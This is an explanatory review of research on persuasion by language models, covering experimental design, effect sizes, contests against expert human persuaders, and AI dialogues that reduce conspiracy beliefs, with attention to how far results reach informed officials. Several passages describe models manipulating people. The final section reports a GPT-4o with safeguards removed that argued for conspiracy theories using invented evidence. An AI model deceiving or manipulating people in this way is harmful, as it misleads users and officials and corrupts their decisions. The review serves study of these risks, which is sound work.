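# Personalized AI persuasion in conversation and how far it reaches informed officials

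## What a persuasion experiment measures

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do through messages or conversation. Most of the systems involved are large language models, programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text and can now hold a conversation on nearly any subject. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that leading models changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did.

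The people whose opinions moved in these experiments were volunteers paid to answer online surveys. Their position is very different from that of an informed official, meaning someone in public office who knows the subject, has advisers and bears the consequences of the decision. To assess how far the results apply to a minister, a general, a judge or a regulator, it helps to know first what the experiments measure.

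### The standard design

Researchers usually recruit from an online panel, a pool of people who take part in internet studies for pay. Prolific is the best known in this field. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) followed a typical procedure. Participants passed a short writing test, gave their consent and some facts about themselves, and received one political issue at random. They rated their agreement with a stance on that issue from 0 to 100 on three questions, and explained their view in a text box. A computer then randomly assigned most of them to talk with a model instructed to persuade them, for two to ten turns (one turn is a participant's message and the model's reply). Afterwards everyone answered the same three questions again.

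The control group doesn't receive the persuasion. In the newer experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, this group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic. That kept the time spent, the typing and the novelty of the chat roughly equal between groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything that preceded the conversation, including traits that nobody recorded.

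Suppose 1,000 people rate their agreement with the statement "The government should raise fuel duty", and the average is 40. Half then discuss fuel duty with an AI that argues for the rise, while the other half chat with an AI about gardening. Afterwards, the fuel-duty group averages 55 and the gardening group 43. The gardening group moved 3 points even though nobody tried to persuade them, so the persuasive effect is the 12-point difference between the two groups' final averages, not the fuel-duty group's full 15-point increase.

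People in the control group also change their answers, for ordinary reasons. They use a slider loosely, think again about a question they have just seen, or give an extreme answer the first time and a milder one the second. This last habit matters most when a researcher looks only at people who began strongly opposed. Some of them chose the bottom of the scale by accident and will move up a little regardless, so a report of how far opponents moved means little without a control group of opponents for comparison. Researchers also adjust statistically for each person's starting opinion, which makes the estimate of the effect more precise.

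What a measured effect means depends on what the comparison group saw. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed their control group an unrelated video. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave theirs information cards that leaned towards one side. An effect measured against slanted cards is how much further the conversation moved people than the cards did. An AI could move people a good deal and still show almost no effect if the cards moved them just as far.

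### One result, several sizes

The same invented experiment can sound modest or dramatic, depending on how its results are reported. In this example, individual answers have a standard deviation, a measure of their spread around the average, of 30 points. People who end up above the midpoint count as supporters, and they make up 40 percent of the gardening group and 56 percent of the fuel-duty group.

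| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw change in the persuaded group | 55 − 40 | 15 points |
| Persuasive effect on the 0–100 scale | 55 − 43 | 12 points |
| Effect in standard deviations | 12 ÷ 30 | 0.4 |
| Effect on the share of supporters | 56 − 40 | 16 points |
| Odds ratio | (56 ÷ 44) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) | 1.9 |
| Persuasion rate | 16 ÷ 60 | 27 percent |

Most of the studies on AI conversation use points on the 0–100 scale, the simplest of these units. For a yes-or-no outcome, one percentage point is one person in a hundred.

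Reporting effects in standard deviations lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but the size of the effect then depends on how much the participants disagreed to begin with. A 12-point shift is 0.4 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 30 points, but 0.8 among people with more similar views, whose standard deviation is 15 points.

The odds ratio takes more care to interpret. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not, and the ratio compares the odds in the two groups. A value of 1 means no difference. Akbulut and colleagues report their results this way. The measure is a sound choice for yes-or-no outcomes, but it can make a small change in a rare event look large. If one person in a hundred signs a petition without any persuasion and two in a hundred sign after it, the odds ratio is slightly above 2, though only one more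 person in a hundred has signed.

The persuasion rate comes from economics, where researchers study messages that reach only part of their audience. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, define it as the percentage who change their behaviour among people who receive the message and are not already convinced:

f = 100 × (yT − yC) ÷ (eT − eC) × 1 ÷ (1 − y0)

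Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action being measured, eT and eC are the shares who received the message, and y0 is the share who would have acted without any message. Where y0 can't be observed, yC stands in for it. In their example, a mailing raises election turnout by one point. If only 10 percent of the treatment group got the mailing, and 80 percent of people vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent.

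In a panel experiment, everyone in the treatment group has the conversation and nobody in the control group does, so the exposure term is 1 and drops out. If a campaign offers the fuel-duty conversation to a whole town, one resident in ten accepts, and those who accept are like their neighbours, support across the town rises by 1.6 points, but the persuasion rate is still 27 percent. The rate excludes reach by design, so anyone who cares about reach has to account for it separately. The rate also needs some caution as a causal claim, because *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a journal article, shows that the usual formula often overstates the true share of people whom a message converts.

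Published studies also report effects in different ways. Chen, Kalla and colleagues report that a chatbot arguing for immigrants' access to cheaper college tuition moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, averaged over three questions. They also report the effect as an increase of about 13 percentage points in support for the tuition policy itself. Most readers would find the second figure more impressive.

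The averages in the table don't predict what any one person will do. A mean shift of 12 points could come from everybody moving by 12, or from one person in five moving by 60 while the others stayed where they were. The difference hardly matters to a campaign that talks to thousands of voters, but it matters a great deal to somebody worried about one particular minister.

### Preregistration, dropout and politeness

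Researchers can analyze a large experiment in many ways, and if they try enough of them, one will show an effect by chance. They guard against this by preregistering, which means filing a public, dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Readers can then tell a planned test from a later discovery. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, for instance, planned their overall test of whether larger models persuade better but added the separate tests for different kinds of model afterwards, and they label each accordingly. An unplanned analysis can still be right, but it deserves less weight until somebody replicates the result.

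Dropout can bias the comparison between randomly assigned groups. If the participants whom the AI irritated most left before the final questions, the average of those who remained would rise even though nobody had changed their mind. In the four studies by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, between 3.5 and 5.0 percent of participants left after being matched with a conversation partner and before giving a final answer, and in two of the studies the rate differed between conditions. The team therefore calculated Lee bounds, which trim the group that kept more of its members until both groups have lost the same share. Removing that group's highest scores in one calculation and its lowest in another gives a best and a worst case. AI still had an advantage over human persuaders in the worst case. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a cruder check, assuming that everyone who left had not changed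 their minds at all, and their main results held.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and oblige them out of politeness, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected. On average this did not change the results, even when they offered money for the expected answer, though the money did have an effect in some cases. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately induced demand effects in 11 standard tasks and put typical bounds on the distortion at 0.13 standard deviations. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence since and judge the likely impact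 to be limited.

Demand effects may look weak only because many participants are barely reading, a possibility discussed in a 2019 post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*. People who skim a paragraph cannot guess its purpose, but those who have just spent a quarter of an hour with a chatbot arguing for higher fuel duty can hardly miss it. The gardening chat does not cancel out their wish to be agreeable about fuel duty. With a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.13 standard deviations is about 4 points, so a cautious reader of the invented experiment might treat up to a third of the 12-point effect as doubtful and keep the rest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give a good reason to keep it, since they found traces of persuasion in people's answers months later, which politeness should not leave.

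Asking the same question twice may also distort the results. Participants may guess the study's purpose, or they may stick to their first answer to be consistent, and these two errors would bias the measured effect in opposite directions. The usual reassurance is a 2021 article that found little distortion, but *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* notes that the article relied on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

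### Reasons, deception and manipulation

A 12-point shift on a scale doesn't show how people were persuaded. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, because a threat or an irresistible incentive takes the choice away. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

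An AI trying to persuade a minister to buy a particular patrol ship is giving reasons if it sets out the rival design's maintenance costs and says where to check them. If it invents the costs, it is deceiving the minister. If it plays on the minister's fear of looking weak in front of colleagues, it is manipulating, even when every sentence is true.

Real conversations can mix legitimate persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about where legitimate influence ends. An opinion scale doesn't distinguish the two, so Akbulut and colleagues record how far participants moved and separately have another language model search the AI's messages for eight manipulative cues, such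 as appeals to guilt or false urgency.

Honest argument can still cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person who is persuaded, with good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. An official who hears accurate evidence for only one side can likewise make a bad decision even if they reason well.

### From a conversation to a decision

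Scholars have long broken persuasion into stages. Chen, Kalla and colleagues borrow a two-step version from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a person must receive a message before accepting it. Therkelsen and Fiebich (2001), in *Message to desired action*, list six hurdles: reach, attention, understanding, belief, recall and action. For an official who faces a costly decision, five links are enough:

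1. The AI's side of the conversation reaches the official.
2. The official engages, which means starting the conversation and staying in it.
3. The official's view changes.
4. The new view lasts until the decision.
5. The official acts on it.

A panel experiment measures the third link well. It provides little evidence about the first, because the researchers recruit the participants and connect them to the AI. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder.

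The evidence on engagement is partial. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues required only two turns for payment, but participants completed seven on average, so people seem willing to continue once they have started. However, these participants had signed up for a study and passed a writing test, and the researchers doubt that many people would sustain such demanding conversations outside a survey.

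Measuring whether a view lasts or leads to action takes extra work that many experiments leave out. Researchers must find the same people again weeks or months later to see whether the view lasts. To see whether it leads to action, they must offer people something to do, which is usually small for reasons of ethics and cost, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus.

The action threshold is how certain a person must be before a step with serious drawbacks seems worth taking, and it may be far higher for an official's decision than for a survey answer. Many analyses will count someone as persuaded if their support for raising fuel duty moves from 40 to 52 on a 100-point scale, because it has crossed the midpoint. A finance minister who makes the same move has gone from mild opposition to near indifference, and few ministers would raise a tax they felt nearly indifferent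 about.

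## Testing AI against human persuaders

Officials already deal with human persuaders, including lobbyists, campaigners and their own colleagues. An AI no more persuasive than these people would still be cheap and available at any hour, but a more persuasive one would be a stronger influence than officials are used to. Researchers compare the two by giving models and people the same role and the same kind of listener. Early studies found them about equally persuasive. In the largest and most recent studies, AI was clearly more persuasive, even when compared with professionals.

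### Contests with paid volunteers

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans through Prolific for ten-minute online debates. Each participant received a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to defend regardless of their own view. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Some opponents saw six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

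People who debated GPT-4 with access to those facts had 81 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated another participant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 26 to 161 percent, so GPT-4 had an advantage, but its size was very uncertain. Without the facts, the advantage was 22 percent, and the interval included zero. The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, above the customary cut-off of 0.05, so it is unclear whether the personal data gave GPT-4 its advantage.

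The debate format makes this result hard to generalize to ordinary conversation. Participants were defending an assigned position, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal facts they tended to become more attached to it. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, so it wrote less than the human debaters, which may have made it less persuasive.

People may also argue badly for views they don't hold, which would make the AI look more persuasive than it is. Among opponents who agreed with the side they defended, GPT-4 with personal facts still had a significant lead, though the sample was small. About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 guessed that it was an AI, and allowing for these guesses hardly changed the result. The objection that the human debaters had little reason to try hard is more difficult to answer, because they earned about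 $3 for completing a debate and nothing extra for changing anyone's mind.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared AI with human persuaders in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which other researchers often cite under the name of Schoenegger, who led an earlier version. In the main experiment, 888 people answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A fifth of them worked alone. The others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, or a human persuader, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was arguing for. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one.

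Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent with a human. Both figures overstate the persuaders' effect, because someone who already knows the right answer will agree with an honest persuader anyway. A better baseline is the 70.2 percent of questions that people working alone got right, and the table gives percentage-point changes from that level.

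| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| Paid humans | +7.8 | −7.8 |

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each one after that, while the human persuaders' results held steady. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time afterward, compared with 72.6 percent before. For human persuaders in the same situation, the rate barely fell. The team had not planned this analysis, so it needs replication, but it is relevant to officials, who tend to deal with the same sources repeatedly and can remember who misled them.

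A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, produced a weaker result. Quiz takers followed it 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent for humans on the same kinds of question, and the difference was not significant. DeepSeek was better than the humans at misleading people. However, the human figures came from the earlier experiment, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

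Despite being paid, the human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Claude also used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally". The team linked part of Claude's lead to these words, but the pattern did not recur in later contests with other models.

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had an AI argue for the middle of the opinion scale instead of one end. In the first of two trials, 811 Americans whose views on US support for Ukraine fell on either side of the midpoint discussed the issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Those who spent six minutes with a chatbot that argued for keeping support at its current level ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint of a seven-point scale than those who talked to a comparison chatbot. Walter had told the comparison chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in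 their opinions, which could have exaggerated the effect. There is little sign that it did, since the gap between liberals and conservatives in that group stayed the same.

The second trial, on immigration, added human persuaders. One group chatted with GPT-4o, and another with a participant from the opposite side of the issue, who could earn $1 by changing their partner's opinion. A third group read the list of arguments that Walter had given to GPT-4o and the human persuaders. Each group had about 280 listeners. All three ended closer to the middle, and the differences between them were not significant. If anything, reading the list worked best and talking to a human worked worst.

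AI and human persuaders appear to have performed about equally, but the trial's design made that result more likely. Walter supplied everyone with the same arguments, which removed much of the advantage a model might gain from knowing more. The trial also had no neutral group, so it compares three methods without showing how much any of them changed people's views. GPT-4o typically used five arguments and the humans three, but people who heard more arguments from GPT-4o changed their views less. This is only a correlation, and Walter's explanation is that the extra arguments added little new information.

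Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates and an early version of the quiz experiment. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, with a confidence interval that included zero. That difference is about half a point on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30.

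The results behind the average varied considerably, and the team attributed about three quarters of that variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the team's search ended in May 2025. The human persuaders were often not especially strong either. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, one of the seven studies, AI and human messages moved opinion about equally, but laypeople had written the human ones.

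When the meta-analysis team considered model, topic and format together, AI did better in conversations than in single messages by about half a standard deviation. They caution that a calculation with so many factors and only twelve results may be fitting noise. The meta-analysis summarizes the early contests fairly, but it is a poor guide to what a 2026 model can do in a conversation.

### Contests with experts

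Hackenburg and colleagues recruited far better human persuaders and gave them far more reason to win. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations. Three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions, and the fourth was about charitable donations. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the three opinion experiments, a typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

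The researchers compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with four kinds of human persuader. On the policy questions, they instructed every model to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in their earlier research.

| Human persuaders | Number | Background | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Prolific participants | 8.2 |
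| Tournament winners | 87 | Prolific participants who came through a four-round persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Competitors at world championship level | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Staff of a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 5.9 |

Four of the debaters were world champions and eleven were continental champions, according to *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, an essay by a former competitor. They chose their issues, did research in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. Before the experiment, each held about five practice conversations with real persuadees, totalling about an hour and a half, without feedback on how persuasive they had been. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, saw the issues a week ahead and also competed for prizes.

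The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points compared with the control group, a respectable result for a short conversation with a stranger. The AI in the same experiment moved it nearly twice as much. Across the first two experiments, the AI's average effect was 13.9 points.

The size of the AI's lead over the debaters depends on the comparison. The 4.6 points in the table come from an analysis that pools the three opinion experiments. The debaters trailed by 6.0 points when compared with only the AI conversations in their own experiment.

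Elite debaters then returned for a second experiment with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The coached debaters wrote slightly longer messages, averaging 59 words instead of 54, and took slightly longer to write them. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, and matched it only when the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length. The gap had been 6.0 points in the first experiment, but coaching may not explain all of the reduction because the figures come from separate experiments.

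An average can hide an unusually persuasive individual, so the team also estimated how much persuaders differed. The debaters held only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, so a few stubborn or agreeable partners could distort a person's results. The researchers used a statistical model to separate this luck from lasting differences in skill. These differences were small, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points within a group. The model detected none among the uncoached debaters, so the team used the 0.7 figure from the other groups as a cautious substitute.

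The gap was more than four points, so a coached debater would have to be about six standard deviations above their group's average to match the AI. The team found no individual in any group who outperformed it. The calculation assumes that skill follows a bell curve, and it can't rule out a rare exceptional persuader whom the researchers didn't recruit. But it is evidence against the idea that a few of the debaters were already better than the AI.

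### Winning a debate and changing a mind

In other contests, judges compare AI with human debaters. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 debates between 20 experienced human debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The debates were Oxford-style, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it, and five people rated each debate. Llama won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, including convincingness and evidence.

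These results don't show how far Llama would change a listener's view, because they come from judges deciding who argued better rather than listeners reporting what they think about fuel duty after hearing the argument. A judge can admire a case and still reject its conclusion, as a member of parliament can praise an opponent's speech and then vote against the motion.

In a 2019 public debate, the audience found an AI more informative than its human opponent but shifted toward the human's side. Project Debater, which IBM had spent about seven years developing, according to Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, argued for subsidizing preschool against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. According to *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, the audience thought by 58 percent to 20 that the AI had given them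 the more enriching content. Yet support for its side fell from 79 percent to 62, while support for Natarajan's side rose from 13 percent to 30. Being informative clearly did not win people over to the AI's side, though it had started with most of the audience's support and so had few people left to persuade and many to lose.

The judge of a debate only listens, and the debaters answer each other without asking about the judge's doubts. In a one-to-one conversation, a persuader can find out that a minister's real objection to a patrol ship is its crew size, and address it. Listeners in a debate also hear the best reply to every argument, so much of each side's effect may cancel out. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, a 2025 paper on a system called TreeDebater, measured both judgments and opinions by having three people score each stage of a debate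 and vote before and after it. TreeDebater shifted more votes than a rival system did. But when both sides argued reasonably well, the audience relied more on their existing beliefs about the motion than on the quality of the debating.

Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' own views tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, whether that side was human or AI. This may be because a strong performance changed raters' minds, or because raters who had come to agree with a side were more inclined to name it the winner.

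Some contests don't measure whether listeners change their opinions. Roush (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, reports that expert debate coaches preferred the cases the system built. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), an automated judge and human judges rated an AI system about equal to or better than ten human debaters. The humans received their lowest marks for language, possibly because software had transcribed their speeches imperfectly and kept their verbal tics.

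### Handicaps on the human side

Even when a study measures the listener's own opinion, its conditions can still favour one side. The early studies were easiest to criticize for their human persuaders, who were volunteers with modest rewards and sometimes wrote barely a sentence. Hackenburg and colleagues largely addressed that criticism. They also checked whether human persuaders tired over several conversations in a row, and found no decline. They accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, whom officials often meet, might do better than the people they tested.

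Typing is a more serious handicap. The elite debaters sent a 54-word message about every 95 seconds, or 34 words a minute including time spent reading and thinking. The AI sent 294 words in less than a second. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A lobbyist answering an official's email has neither restriction and can paste from a briefing prepared months ago.

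The researchers argue that without the ban, human persuaders could have pasted in text from an AI, and the contest would no longer have compared humans with machines. Salvi and colleagues had to discard 20 debates because a participant had clearly used an AI or copied text from elsewhere, even though the rules forbade it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the ban may have slowed the humans down compared with settings where they could use prepared answers.

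Whether speed should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. To test whether AI makes better arguments than a champion debater, an experiment should give both the same number of words, and under that condition they tied. An experiment on how an AI could affect an official's opinion need not slow the AI down, because whoever deploys it won't. But the human persuader should then have normal working conditions too, including time to prepare a written case, and no experiment has yet arranged that.

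Text may favour AI. People speak several times faster than the debaters typed, and a speaking AI can go no faster than its listener can follow, so a spoken contest would remove much of the difference in how much each side can say. Humans might also gain from rapport and standing in a courtroom or a negotiation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies as reason to doubt that this would help much. Political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text, and skilled, nonjudgmental listening added nothing to the persuasive effect of video conversations. We cannot infer from either result how an AI would fare against a person face to face.

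The listeners were volunteers, and many took part several times. The AI's lead also appeared in people's first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the team examined, so it doesn't seem to depend on practised survey-takers or on one type of person. But these checks cover only volunteers, so they provide little evidence about people who would never sign up to discuss policy with an unknown partner.

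Finally, the persuaders and the people they tried to persuade were strangers. Much persuasion by text happens between people who know each other, such as friends, or doctors and their patients, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that such relationships can make messages unusually effective. They acknowledge that AI may not have the same advantage over someone the listener already trusts. Ministers get much of their advice from people they have worked with for years, and none of these contests included such a persuader.

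## Changing belief in conspiracy theories

In the contests between AI and human persuaders, the researchers chose the issue, and some listeners may never have given it much thought. Officials, however, often hold firm views on subjects they have dealt with for years. In research on AI persuasion, the closest equivalent to persuading such officials is a series of experiments on conspiracy theories. In most of these experiments, participants name a theory they already believe and write down their reasons, which the AI can then address directly.

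Many psychologists expected facts to do little to change belief in conspiracy theories. According to one influential view, people hold these beliefs to satisfy a need for control or certainty, which evidence does not remove. Others emphasize group loyalty, which gives believers a motive to ignore evidence against their side. Earlier attempts to counter conspiracy theories had an average effect of only 0.16 standard deviations, and many of them involved people who did not hold the belief in question.

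### The 2024 trial

Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), tested a different explanation, that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Two people who think the US government planned the September 11 attacks may rely on quite different evidence, and a standard leaflet will miss much of it. The team ran two experiments with American online volunteers, using nearly the same steps in both:

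1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence or events that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the theory into one sentence. The participant rated this sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only people who gave it at least 50.
3. A computer assigned most participants to discuss their theory with the model. The rest, the control group, chatted with it about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better pets.
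4. In the first group, the model received the participant's theory, evidence and rating, and an instruction to argue against the theory. The conversation lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes.
5. The participant rated the same sentence again.

All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Most of those who discussed their theory therefore still leaned towards believing it, but with less confidence.

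The effect in the first experiment was 1.15 standard deviations, which is large partly because the researchers kept only believers, whose ratings varied little.

The team contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change from their ratings just after the conversation. About 14 percent did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of those participants had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

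The AI had less effect on people who cared most about their theory. Among those who called it extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. The effect was larger among people who had more trust in AI or public institutions.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The AI did not significantly reduce belief in these, although there were too few cases to say much more.

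### Errors in the published data

In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the trial, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about an article while an investigation continues. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had described one set of screening rules but applied another in their analysis, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the original results in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

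In September 2026 the researchers posted corrected files in their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples contain 748 and 1,346 people, and the archive's summary still gives a reduction in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The effects described above come from the original article, so their decimals may not be reliable.

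Results from new participants are more reassuring because they do not depend on the faulty files. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the finding in two independent experiments. The original team has also reproduced it with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory and by 1.4 points in the control group.

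### Removing one ingredient at a time

That repetition is part of *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), two experiments with 2,193 Americans on why the conversations work. One experiment used the 2024 procedure but changed a single feature for each group. Participants began about 82 percent sure of their theory. This experiment had no control group, so the table shows how much belief fell from before the conversation to after it.

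| Change to the 2024 procedure | Fall in belief (points) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |
| AI had to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| AI had to keep its replies short | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
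| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |

Only the ban on evidence clearly weakened the effect. The AI still told participants that their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals. In 91 percent of its opening messages it asked the participant to think about people the events had affected, such as the victims of September 11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The ban also removed sources, precise detail and reasoning, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

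The AI was just as effective when the researchers told it to inform people rather than persuade them. It did less to build rapport but presented about as much evidence against the theory. An AI can evidently change minds without sounding like an advocate, so it might also sway an official who thinks they are only asking for background.

Shortening the AI's replies halved its word count and cut its factual claims by about a third, but did not weaken the effect either. On British policy issues, by contrast, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when told to supply many facts.

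Officials usually know that a lobbyist wants something from them, so the group who knew the AI's aim is especially relevant. Adjusted for starting beliefs, their belief fell by 1.8 points less than under the original procedure. The plausible range is from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more, so knowing the aim may have made no difference or may have removed about half the effect. Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 97 percent that this group kept at least half the effect. Their participants were volunteers with no particular reason to resent the attempt, and a warning may weaken persuasion more on political topics.

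In the other experiment, some participants received a single message from the AI instead of a conversation. The message responded to the theory and reasons they had written down, and belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation. A memo might therefore achieve most of what a conversation does if its author knows and addresses the reader's reasons. The AI had those reasons in every version, so neither experiment shows how much the effect depends on them.

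### When little evidence exists

If an AI changes belief in conspiracy theories mainly by presenting evidence, it should struggle when there isn't much evidence to present. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method within days of two shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump.

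Belief in the participant's own theory fell by about 7 points more than in a control group in both experiments. It also fell by about 6 points more than among people who read a list of known facts. The effect is roughly half what the same method achieved on older theories, though the samples and models differed. After the Trump shooting, the AI relied less on evidence than it had with older theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, asked what would support the participant's suspicion, and recommended reliable sources.

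The conversations didn't significantly raise trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because no clear explanation existed yet. Two months later, people who had discussed the shooting with the AI were less inclined to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden, but discussing the Kirk killing had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church attack in Michigan a few weeks later.

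A minister in the first days of a crisis also has few established facts and many rumours. These results suggest that an AI could still weaken the minister's suspicion by pointing out how little evidence supports it. They don't show that it could persuade the minister to accept a particular alternative explanation.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

False evidence can persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A computer then assigned each person to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. In three experiments, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. In the other, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

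The table gives the average change in belief, in points. Its last column gives the share of the AI's factual claims that an automated fact-checker rated false when the AI argued for the theory.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5 |
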